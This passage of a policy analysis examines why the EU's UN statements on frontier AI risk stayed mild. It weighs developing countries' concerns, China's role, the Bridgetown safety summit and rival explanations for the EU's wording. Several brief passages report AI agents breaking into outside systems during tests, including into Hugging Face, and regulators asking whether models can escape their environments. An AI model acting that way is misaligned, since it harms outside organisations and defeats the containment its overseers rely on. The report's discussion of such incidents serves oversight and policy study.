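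The speeches showed a different disagreement, in which the EU risked friction over who controls the Panel rather than over what it might find. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and fifteen other countries, urged the experts to uphold the Panel's "scientific excellence and independence". China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue in the Panel's work, and Iran wanted the experts to hear developing countries. None of the fifteen countries was African, Latin American or South Asian, though the EU tends to recruit such support among its neighbours and close partners.

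### Crowding out development

Negotiating time is limited, and a small country's mission may have one diplomat for all of digital policy. Time spent defining loss of control leaves less for discussing fellowships or computing power. Developing countries could reasonably resent a new subject for that reason alone, even if they agreed with everything said about it.

So far, the development items have not lost prominence. While negotiators were drafting resolution 79/325, the Dialogue's capacity topic grew much longer, while its safety topic did not. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists bridging AI divides as one of the Dialogue's four themes, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts it on the first afternoon in Geneva, a day before the session on safety. The areas of agreement the co-chairs identified afterwards included capacity gaps, but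 not safety as a separate subject.

If either subject has displaced the other at the UN, development has displaced frontier risk. Even that is uncertain, because nobody has documented a trade of one for the other.

The problem could become more serious if it affected funding. Donors who paid for laboratories to test frontier models might spend less on teachers, electricity or chips, and developing countries would notice those cuts more than an extra paragraph on frontier risk. This is a prediction, as no government is known to have moved funds in this way.

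### Restricting access to models and chips

The best-documented fear among developing countries is that safety will become a reason to keep powerful AI in a few countries. At the Security Council meeting that France convened in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that efforts to pace the frontier "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion.

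Dar was speaking two days after the launch of the Call for Control, at a meeting chaired by an EU member, so this is the closest anyone has come to publicly rebuking the European approach. But he was responding to proposals to slow AI development, which the Call does not contain, and he did not blame the EU. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reports that he considered human control the foremost priority and wanted people to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He set a condition for supporting safety measures but did not reject them.

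Pakistan's defence minister had made a similar point a year earlier, telling the Council that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", according to the newspaper Dawn. In the same debate, China's vice foreign minister complained about "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS took as a reference to American export controls on technology. European diplomats who warn about dangerous models may face complaints about those controls, even though the EU did not write them.

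The suspicion has some basis in what AI companies do. When their models became good at finding software flaws in the spring of 2026, they limited access to selected organisations. This is sensible because attackers could use the same models, but it lets the selected organisations repair their systems first. A bank in Lagos or a hospital in Dhaka may find it harder to be selected than a large firm in Frankfurt, and would stay exposed for longer.

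Restrictions on open models would be especially hard on poorer countries, because those are the models they can run without a developer's permission. The AI Act does not ban open models, but its systemic-risk duties apply to them too, and a developer could respond by keeping its best model closed.

In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets, which could feed the same suspicion. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by then, compared with nine countries and nine companies on the official list from the launch. If a developer refused, customers in the countries that applied the condition would lose access to its models. France could probably find a substitute more easily than Sierra Leone, which has signed the Paris Call.

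No developing country is known to have refused a European request at the UN because it feared losing access to models or chips. But the fear is on record and specific, and a delegation that ignored it would be taking a risk.

### Rules that others wrote

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not simply receive standards and norms they had not adequately helped to create, and could not be "reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Lamola made a similar claim for Africa, which he said "must have a stake in shaping the rules".

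The EU is vulnerable to this complaint because its systemic-risk rules were written by European lawmakers and by experts the Commission convened. When António Costa held up the AI Act as a model in 2025, a minister from a country that had no part in it could have heard an invitation to adopt someone else's law. This would apply as much to the Act's rules on discrimination or banned uses as to those on frontier models. The problem therefore comes from exporting EU law in general, and a speech on human rights that praised the Act could provoke the same complaint.

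The signatures on the Call for Control suggest that developing countries can accept a text that others drafted. Norway and Finland launched it, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed. Three days after the launch, South Africa's Lamola asked the Assembly for an African stake in the rules. South Africa evidently saw no contradiction between signing the Call and asking for this stake, perhaps because the signatories had addressed their request for a new institution to all UN members. But Kenya and South Africa are only two of the Group of 77's poorer members, and most of the others have never had to take a public position on the Call.

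European governments have tried to soften the complaint by inviting more countries. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, France involved India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea in the AI discussions of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, in the summer of 2026, on subjects including incident sharing and AI infrastructure. Guests can comment on the hosts' plans, but they do not have the standing they have in the General Assembly. Proposing frontier-risk wording at the UN would answer the complaint better than keeping the subject in smaller groups.

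### Goodwill for human rights wording

The EU asks a lot of other governments on human rights. In April 2026, for example, it requested a way to track their commitments. A delegation can insist on only so many things, so persuading the Group of 77 to accept a sentence on loss of control might make it harder for the EU to win one on surveillance.

This mechanism is entirely inferred. The EU raised human rights in nearly all its speeches, which is consistent with the mechanism but weak evidence for it, because a delegation that simply cared more about rights than about frontier models would have done the same. No published draft or speech documents an exchange of one for the other.

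There is also reason to doubt that frontier-risk wording would lose the EU much support among developing countries. Many governments resent clauses on surveillance because they concern how governments treat their own citizens. A requirement that developers test the most capable models for biological misuse would instead fall on a small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, so a government with a poor human rights record might find it easier to accept. The foreign minister of Belarus, which is no ally of the EU on human rights, passed on a warning about runaway AI in the 2025 debate.

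Some Southern civil society groups call for limits on AI and human oversight as part of a rights agenda. In April 2026, organisations including Colombia's Fundación Karisma, Brazil's InternetLab and the African group Paradigm Initiative sent the Dialogue a joint contribution. Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026) lists its three priorities as red lines for unacceptable uses of AI, clear standards for human oversight, and human rights due diligence, in which organisations check throughout an AI system's life whether it could violate rights. The groups were concerned more with mass surveillance and discriminatory decisions than with bioweapons.

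### China as the voice of development

China has presented itself at the UN as the defender of countries that AI could leave behind. It led the Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. At the launch of the Dialogue in 2025, it warned that AI governance might become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and CSIS described China as closely aligned with developing countries. China has also been setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Dar announced Pakistan's founding membership in the same speech in which he warned about gatekeeping.

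If European diplomats spent their speaking time on catastrophic risk, China could tell developing countries that only Beijing was interested in their needs. Dar's speech comes closest to a documented case, because he voiced his fear of exclusion and supported the Chinese initiative on the same occasion, though he did not say that one had led to the other.

The order of events makes a causal link doubtful. China had taken up this role by September 2025, when the EU was still saying almost nothing about frontier models at the UN. The Group of 77 has also long negotiated jointly with China, as the "Group of 77 and China", on many subjects besides AI. CSIS attributes China's larger role to the withdrawal of the United States from these talks, which is a better explanation.

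Europe's silence on frontier risk has therefore not prevented the outcome Europe might have wanted to avoid. China also has a weakness as a spokesman for developing countries, because it is one of the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models. Guterres has warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. Countries in Africa and the Caribbean have reason to want protection from both.

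### Developing countries that raise the danger themselves

Poorer countries may have more to fear from frontier risk than rich ones. A large European bank can pay a security team to repair flaws within hours of a warning, and its government can investigate an attack. A small state that depends on the same software may have neither such a team nor the means to investigate. The argument that frontier-risk language would lose the EU much support among developing countries assumes that frontier risk is mainly a worry of rich countries.

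Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Answering questions there, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay compensation when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that the government should have a "kill switch" to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. Being able to stop the service, she said, "has to be a condition of the sale".

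A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados was using misbehaved, but not if an agent attacked from a server abroad, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. In that case, compensation would at least give the developer a reason to contain its models. The AI Act offers other countries neither measure. Mottley was therefore asking for tougher measures than the EU has proposed at the UN. Unlike Dar, who worried that others would cut Pakistan off, she wanted Barbados to control the switch.

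In the 2025 Security Council debate, several developing countries had already raised dangers that appear in the EU's Code of Practice. Guatemala suggested red lines for AI that copies itself or helps create weapons of mass destruction. The vice-president of Yemen feared that terrorists could use AI to cause an escalation "that we might not be able to control in the future". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said Africa had suffered after every critical invention, and asked for a global framework to limit the harm a few countries and companies could do with the power of AI. Algeria refused to let Africa be "transformed into a lab rat" for new technologies, in effect demanding that they be tested before release.

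allAfrica's *Somalia* reports that Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, asked in that debate for both international regulation and fair access. He also spoke of a risk of "digital colonialism". Panama made the same joint demand, wanting a framework that would ensure equal access as well as effective regulation.

Much of this was about war, terrorism and power in general, and only Guatemala clearly described the typical dangers of frontier models. The same caution applies to Pakistan's later appeal to the Council for guardrails, which Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reported in November, because Pakistan was discussing an arms race and human control over nuclear weapons.

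Other developing countries reject the emphasis on danger. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly in September 2026, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He said AI could serve war, but also health care, schools and farming. Nigeria had agreed to the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and to the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, so either its view has changed or it objects more to the prominence of such warnings than to their content. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, but he was arguing for free markets, which had little to do with a digital divide.

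Shettima's sentence is the best evidence that frontier-risk language could meet open resistance, but it comes from only one government. Of the eleven governments whose positions Jahangir and Hendrix collected, only Nigeria and Argentina clearly pushed back against a focus on risk. That sample is a journalists' selection, not a count of the 128 statements that mentioned AI, but it does not support the idea that a united bloc would punish the EU for raising the subject.

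### The Bridgetown summit

The Bridgetown meeting is the clearest sign that the two agendas can fit in one text. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the meeting was meant to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to respond. Guterres asked governments there to start work on a risk management framework, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced AI models, and support to help every country implement the measures. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

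Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This appeal is grade 2 on the four-grade scale, and it came from a summit co-hosted by a small island state. In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. They also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to guarantee every country a basic level of computing power.

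According to 尚 and 谭, Mottley justified this combination by saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. On that view, money for skills and chips also pays for safety, and a warning about frontier models is an argument for more help.

The summit is weaker evidence than a UN resolution would be. The 250 or so delegates included companies, safety institutes, academics and civil society groups, so the proposals were not necessarily government policy. Nobody had to negotiate them with all 193 UN members, and a government that disliked the subject could stay away.

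### Evaluation capacity for all regions

European governments had been moving towards the same combination. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025, a speaker for a bloc whose priorities match the EU's argued that the Panel and the Dialogue would build members' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". According to a United Nations account, the speaker added that developing countries would benefit most. This was a modest offer, since the Panel's reports would not supply those countries with computers.

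The Call for Control, in which the President of Finland and other leaders asked governments to give every region access to "trusted evaluation" as well as expertise, went further. In Bridgetown, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish ministry's main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. Any EU speech of the previous year could have included that message, but Ranne had linked it to a text about frontier models.

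Evaluation can serve both safety and development. In a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Suppose a regional centre in Nairobi put the same dangerous requests to a model in English and Swahili, and native speakers judged the answers. If the model refused in English but helped in Swahili, the centre could warn the developer and other governments. The same staff and chips could test whether the model gives correct medical advice in Swahili, which matters as much for development as for safety.

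Testing for the most severe risks would be harder to share. It takes specialists in biology or cyberattacks, and often privileged access to an unreleased model. A centre that can find unsafe answers in Swahili may be unable to tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. For such tests, most countries would still have to rely on the developer, a foreign safety institute or the kind of international institution the Call's signatories asked UN members to explore.

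A programme limited to evaluation could also leave developing countries as the "mere users" that Kayikwamba Wagner described, because evaluators check models that somebody else has built. The Bridgetown proposal for regional computing pools avoids this, since the chips could be used to build models as well as to test them, but it would cost far more than training evaluators.

The Call for Control has no budget for any of this. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and European governments could pay into it and reserve part of their contribution for testing. The EU would then give developing countries something they had asked for and a way to check the most capable models themselves.

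## Other explanations of the EU's choice of words

The EU may have kept its wording mild to avoid losing developing countries' support, but at least four other reasons are plausible. All 27 governments had to agree on each speech. The EU may have preferred to deal with frontier risk outside the UN. Its own policy was moving towards competitiveness and simpler rules. And the United States opposed any UN role in governing AI. Each reason should produce a different pattern in when the wording changed, who used sharper words, and where.

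| Explanation | Timing | Speaker | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 27 | Wording changes slowly, after governments agree on new language | Single governments and the Commission are sharper than anyone speaking for all 27 | Common statements are mild everywhere |
| Preference for other places | UN wording stays mild while work on frontier risk grows elsewhere | Technology officials discuss frontier risk, but not with UN audiences | Sharper in the G7, the OECD, the safety institutes' network and enforcement |
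| Turn to competitiveness | Warnings fade from late 2024 | The Commission, which proposed the simpler rules, is among the mildest | As mild at home as abroad |
| American opposition | Wording weakens from January 2025 and stays weak while Washington objects | EU representatives avoid proposals for UN powers | Milder at the UN than in meetings without the United States |

Three events offer the best test of these expectations. On 14 May 2026, the EU delegation mentioned "systemic" risks in passing. In July, the Commission's Roberto Viola, speaking for all 27 governments, referred to "frontier AI". In September, Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for Control on behalf of the Commission alone.

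### Agreement among 27 governments

EU diplomats reused a lot of their own text. The European Union closed its April 2026 speech in Geneva with a paragraph on global governance "rooted in a human-centric approach" that it had already read out in New York. In May it wanted developers to design AI systems that promote "dignity, equality, and human rights", and in June it repeated the sentence with "inclusivity" added. In September 2025 it had said that the Panel and the Dialogue would foster "shared knowledge, common understanding, and pooled experiences", and it used a lightly edited version of that phrase the following April.

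If agreement among the 27 governments were the main constraint, one would expect the EU to reuse sentences they had already accepted, because that is quick and any government may comment on a new one. This also helps explain why the speeches stayed with rights and development, the wording the governments had most recently agreed on for digital diplomacy. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on Advancing the International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), which ministers approved that November, call for a "human-centric, human rights-based" approach to digital technologies. They list "secure and trustworthy AI" among areas for global standards but do not mention frontier models, systemic risk from AI, or the two new UN bodies.

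The pattern of speakers also fits this explanation. Latvia's foreign minister was more specific about threats when speaking for her own country than for the EU. France raised loss of control at the Security Council on its own behalf, and von der Leyen signed a text that 19 member governments had not signed. António Costa, who represents the national leaders jointly, spoke in general terms the same week.

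But in 2023 the governments had also approved much sharper wording, the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, and a diplomat looking for safe language could have copied it. There are two possible reasons nobody did, though neither is documented. The governments had only endorsed a text that others negotiated, which is easier than writing a warning of their own, and the officials who prepare UN speeches may have had little to do with the AI summits.

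The change between May and July is a bigger problem for the explanation that the 27 member states needed to agree. In less than eight weeks, their common position went from an ambiguous "systemic" to a sentence about frontier AI and cross-border preparedness, with no known new Council text in between. They could evidently agree on new wording quickly when events gave them a reason. The need for agreement therefore explains why the EU repeated its earlier wording better than it explains why nobody proposed a stronger sentence sooner or, if somebody did, who blocked it.

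### A preference for other places

EU officials may have considered frontier risk too technical or too sensitive for a body of 193 states, and they had other forums for discussing it. The May speech, EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), referred to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the AI summits and the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 had drawn up a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Some member states were also protective of such forums. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that in the Security Council's September 2025 debate France supported discussing AI there but cautioned the Council to work with other processes, including the AI summits.

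However, the May speech does not read like an attempt to keep a subject away from the UN. The delegation hoped the Dialogue would turn the principles of these other bodies into workable commitments, and suggested a roadmap that would put the Dialogue at the centre of a coherent approach to global governance. In June the EU asked the Scientific Panel's co-chairs how they might provide "interim advisories or rapid-response assessments" between annual reports, because AI capabilities were changing faster than a yearly cycle. The EU would have had little reason to ask for this if it wanted the UN to stay out of fast-moving frontier questions.

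There is also little public evidence that the EU spoke more sharply in the alternative forums. The European Commission's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), a June review of the strategy's first year for governments in the Council, has one sentence on the Global Dialogue. In the G7, it lists EU support for better global governance of AI, the use of AI in developing countries and the protection of minors. In the G20, it lists support for responsible use of AI. It does not mention frontier risk under either forum. The review is an eight-page summary for ministers and leaves out a great deal. Officials in the G7 or the safety institutes' network may also discuss dangerous models in private, but the EU's public silence was not limited to the UN.

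### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Of the other explanations, enforcement has the best evidence. After the intrusions of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

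The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin five days later, she added two more subjects, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. She did not name any company.

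On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

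The cases may depend on how far the Act applies to research inside a company. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the companies' conduct lies outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could do little under these rules about an unreleased model that attacked an outside firm during a test until the company released the model. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would mean that the company should have assessed the danger of an escape before starting the test.

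Virkkunen's remarks closely match what one would expect if the EU's choice of words depends on the speaker and venue. The Commission's top technology official described containment, outside evaluation and monitoring in detail to an audience in Dublin and to the AI Act's experts, while no EU representative is known to have done so at the UN. The timing fits less well with the idea that the Commission's enforcement powers served as a substitute for diplomacy. The Commission gained those powers only on 2 August 2026, so they cannot explain the previous year's speeches unless officials were already counting on them.

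If EU speakers had been holding back because their rules carried no penalties, they should have become more specific once penalties became available in August. Costa did not mention the rules when he addressed the General Assembly in September, but one speech is a small sample. Since October the Commission has had another reason for caution, because a regulator preparing a case usually avoids explaining in public how the law applies to that case.

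Von der Leyen's signature is harder to reconcile with a preference for enforcement at home. Seven weeks after her own officials received their enforcement powers, she signed a request for UN members to explore a new international institution, when she could have pointed to the AI Act instead. The dispute over research suggests one reason, which is that an international standard could cover activities to which EU law may not apply.

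### Competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the AI Act entered into force. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) traces the proposal to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak productivity and to a November 2024 declaration calling for a "simplification revolution" in EU rules. Industry representatives far outnumbered civil society groups at the Commission's five consultation meetings on the proposal.

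The Commission wanted to delay the duties for high-risk systems until technical standards and guidance were ready, but by no more than 16 months. The Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but insisted on fixed dates. In their negotiating positions, they were also less willing than the Commission to loosen the rules on sensitive personal data, and both wanted to ban apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament approved its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Fudan's analysts concluded that the lawmakers were postponing duties and extending the law in places without lowering its standards.

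The Omnibus is a mixed sign of policy direction, and it is a poor explanation for silence about systemic risk in particular. The final law did not change the dates for general-purpose models. If EU speakers had followed it, they would have said less about high-risk systems, whose rules were being delayed, and more about the most capable models, whose rules were on schedule. Instead, the delegation asked in May for shared ways to evaluate "high-risk AI systems", and in July Viola described the Act without mentioning its rules for general-purpose models.

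The EU also demanded more on human rights than would be likely if competitiveness alone explained its wording, since duties to prevent discrimination or protect personal data fall on European companies as well as American ones. In May, the delegation objected that the Dialogue's fourth theme put human rights on the same footing as transparency and human oversight. It argued that rights are binding obligations, while the other two are mostly safeguards that help to enforce them. In April, the EU had wanted to rename the theme to emphasize the "human-centric" idea.

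The turn to competitiveness did affect the tone. In his July speech for the European Union, Viola promoted an "AI-first approach", new computing centres and industrial robots before he discussed the dangers. He also stressed that EU law intervenes only where risk is too high, which sounds like an attempt to reassure investors. Yet the economic message did not displace the warning, because the same speech was the first of the EU's common statements in this period to treat frontier AI as a danger that countries must face together. If the Commission's economic agenda were holding the wording back, one would also expect the Commission to be the mildest speaker, and it was not.

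By September, concern about competitiveness may even have made it easier for the EU to talk about frontier risk. In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was supposed to be essential to the continent's independence. If Europe mainly wants to use frontier models rather than build them, strict rules for their developers burden European industry less.

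Von der Leyen drew a similar conclusion in the same speech. She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier", and called on countries to work together on testing and evaluating frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Five days later she signed the Call for Control. Because she delivered the Commission's messages on both growth and danger in the same week, it is hard to treat the message on growth as the reason for silence about danger.

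### American opposition to UN governance

The United States changed its position quickly. In late 2024 it hosted a Security Council debate on AI, and less than a year later it told the Council that it rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center described this as a different tone. In February 2026, after the US had voted against the Scientific Panel's members, its representative told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington and told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

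The EU's wording became sharper as these objections accumulated, which suggests that they did not restrain it. Viola raised frontier AI in Geneva eleven days after Helberg's speech. Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control two days before the White House science adviser again warned the Security Council against global governance. American allies in Europe had also voted for the Panel in February, even though Washington had called the vote to oppose the Panel.

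The earlier timing doesn't fit this explanation either. Before January 2025, the US government supported UN work on AI and led the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, but EU speakers said little about frontier models at the UN during that time.

The United States also objected to giving the UN authority over AI, not to language about frontier risks. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that President Donald Trump acknowledged real risks from AI when he addressed the Assembly in September 2025. He said the US would develop an AI system to help enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, and that the UN could play a "constructive" role in particular projects. An EU warning that a frontier model could help terrorists build a biological weapon probably would not have drawn American objections, but a call for binding global rules would have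 risked them.

Deference to Washington would have produced nearly the opposite record. The EU asked for a mechanism to track governments' commitments in April 2026, shared binding principles in May, and global rules with a central role for the UN in September. Biological weapons would have been a less risky subject, but the EU never mentioned them in the seven speeches from September 2025 to July 2026.

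American opposition did not make ambitious wording pointless either. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, where it lost the vote on the Panel heavily. The United Nations reported that the Group of 77 and China asked on the day of that vote for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include developing countries fairly. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted in September that China was open to international oversight within the UN. A majority without the United States could have adopted wording about OpenAI and Anthropic, although it could not inspect them. But the EU would have had to give up consensus, which most delegations value highly.

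A narrower version of this explanation fits better. The EU's rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, so praising those rules at the UN would in effect have meant asking other countries to regulate the same companies. That could have caused trouble with Washington over trade, regardless of anyone's view of the UN. It would explain why EU representatives praised the AI Act in general but omitted these rules. Still, if the Commission was so worried about offending Washington, it is odd that it went on to question OpenAI and Anthropic formally and prepare to investigate them, since a large fine would be a much greater provocation than a sentence in a speech.

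### Explanations the record cannot tell apart

The need for 27 governments to agree explains how an objection takes effect, while the other three explanations are reasons a government might object. A government might have a clause on frontier models removed because it feared American tariffs, wanted to protect a company at home, or thought the G7 was the right place for the issue. The resulting statement would be equally mild in each case. Without the drafts and the governments' comments on them, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or whether anyone proposed the clause at all.

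The mention of "systemic and universal risks" in May is particularly hard to use as a test. It could be what remained of a stronger sentence after 27 governments edited it, or a first step by officials who wanted to raise the AI Act's concern at the UN. The wording might also have come from the Digital Services Act, which does not deal with frontier models. The European Commission's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) uses "systemic risks" for the dangers that the largest online platforms must assess under that act. A diplomat who had worked on the strategy could have used the word out of habit.

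The July speech is also hard to interpret because a Commission official gave it just after the Panel's report. Viola may have pushed for the words "frontier AI" because his department supervises such models, or the 27 governments may have wanted them whoever was speaking. A speech by the New York delegation in the same week would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The September signature has the same problem. Von der Leyen did not need the agreement of the 27 member states, was speaking outside the UN's formal procedures, and was responding to intrusions that happened after Viola spoke. The need for agreement among member states, a preference for other forums, and a wish to avoid a quarrel with developing countries inside the UN would each explain a sharper text from the Commission outside it. The Call's request to UN members counts somewhat against a preference for other forums,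 but not decisively, since the proposed institution need not be part of the UN.

The evidence counts most clearly against the strong versions of two explanations. American opposition cannot be the main reason for the EU's silence, which began before that opposition and eased while it continued. The turn to competitiveness cannot explain why the EU said least about the rules that the Omnibus had left on schedule. The need for agreement among the 27 member states fits more of the record, especially the repeated sentences and the contrast between common and individual statements, but partly because it is compatible with almost any mild wording. The written paper that the EU promised the Dialogue's co-chairs in April 2026 would be a better test. If that paper discussed general-purpose models in detail, the member states were able to agree on the substance, and something else must explain why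 they left it out of their speeches.
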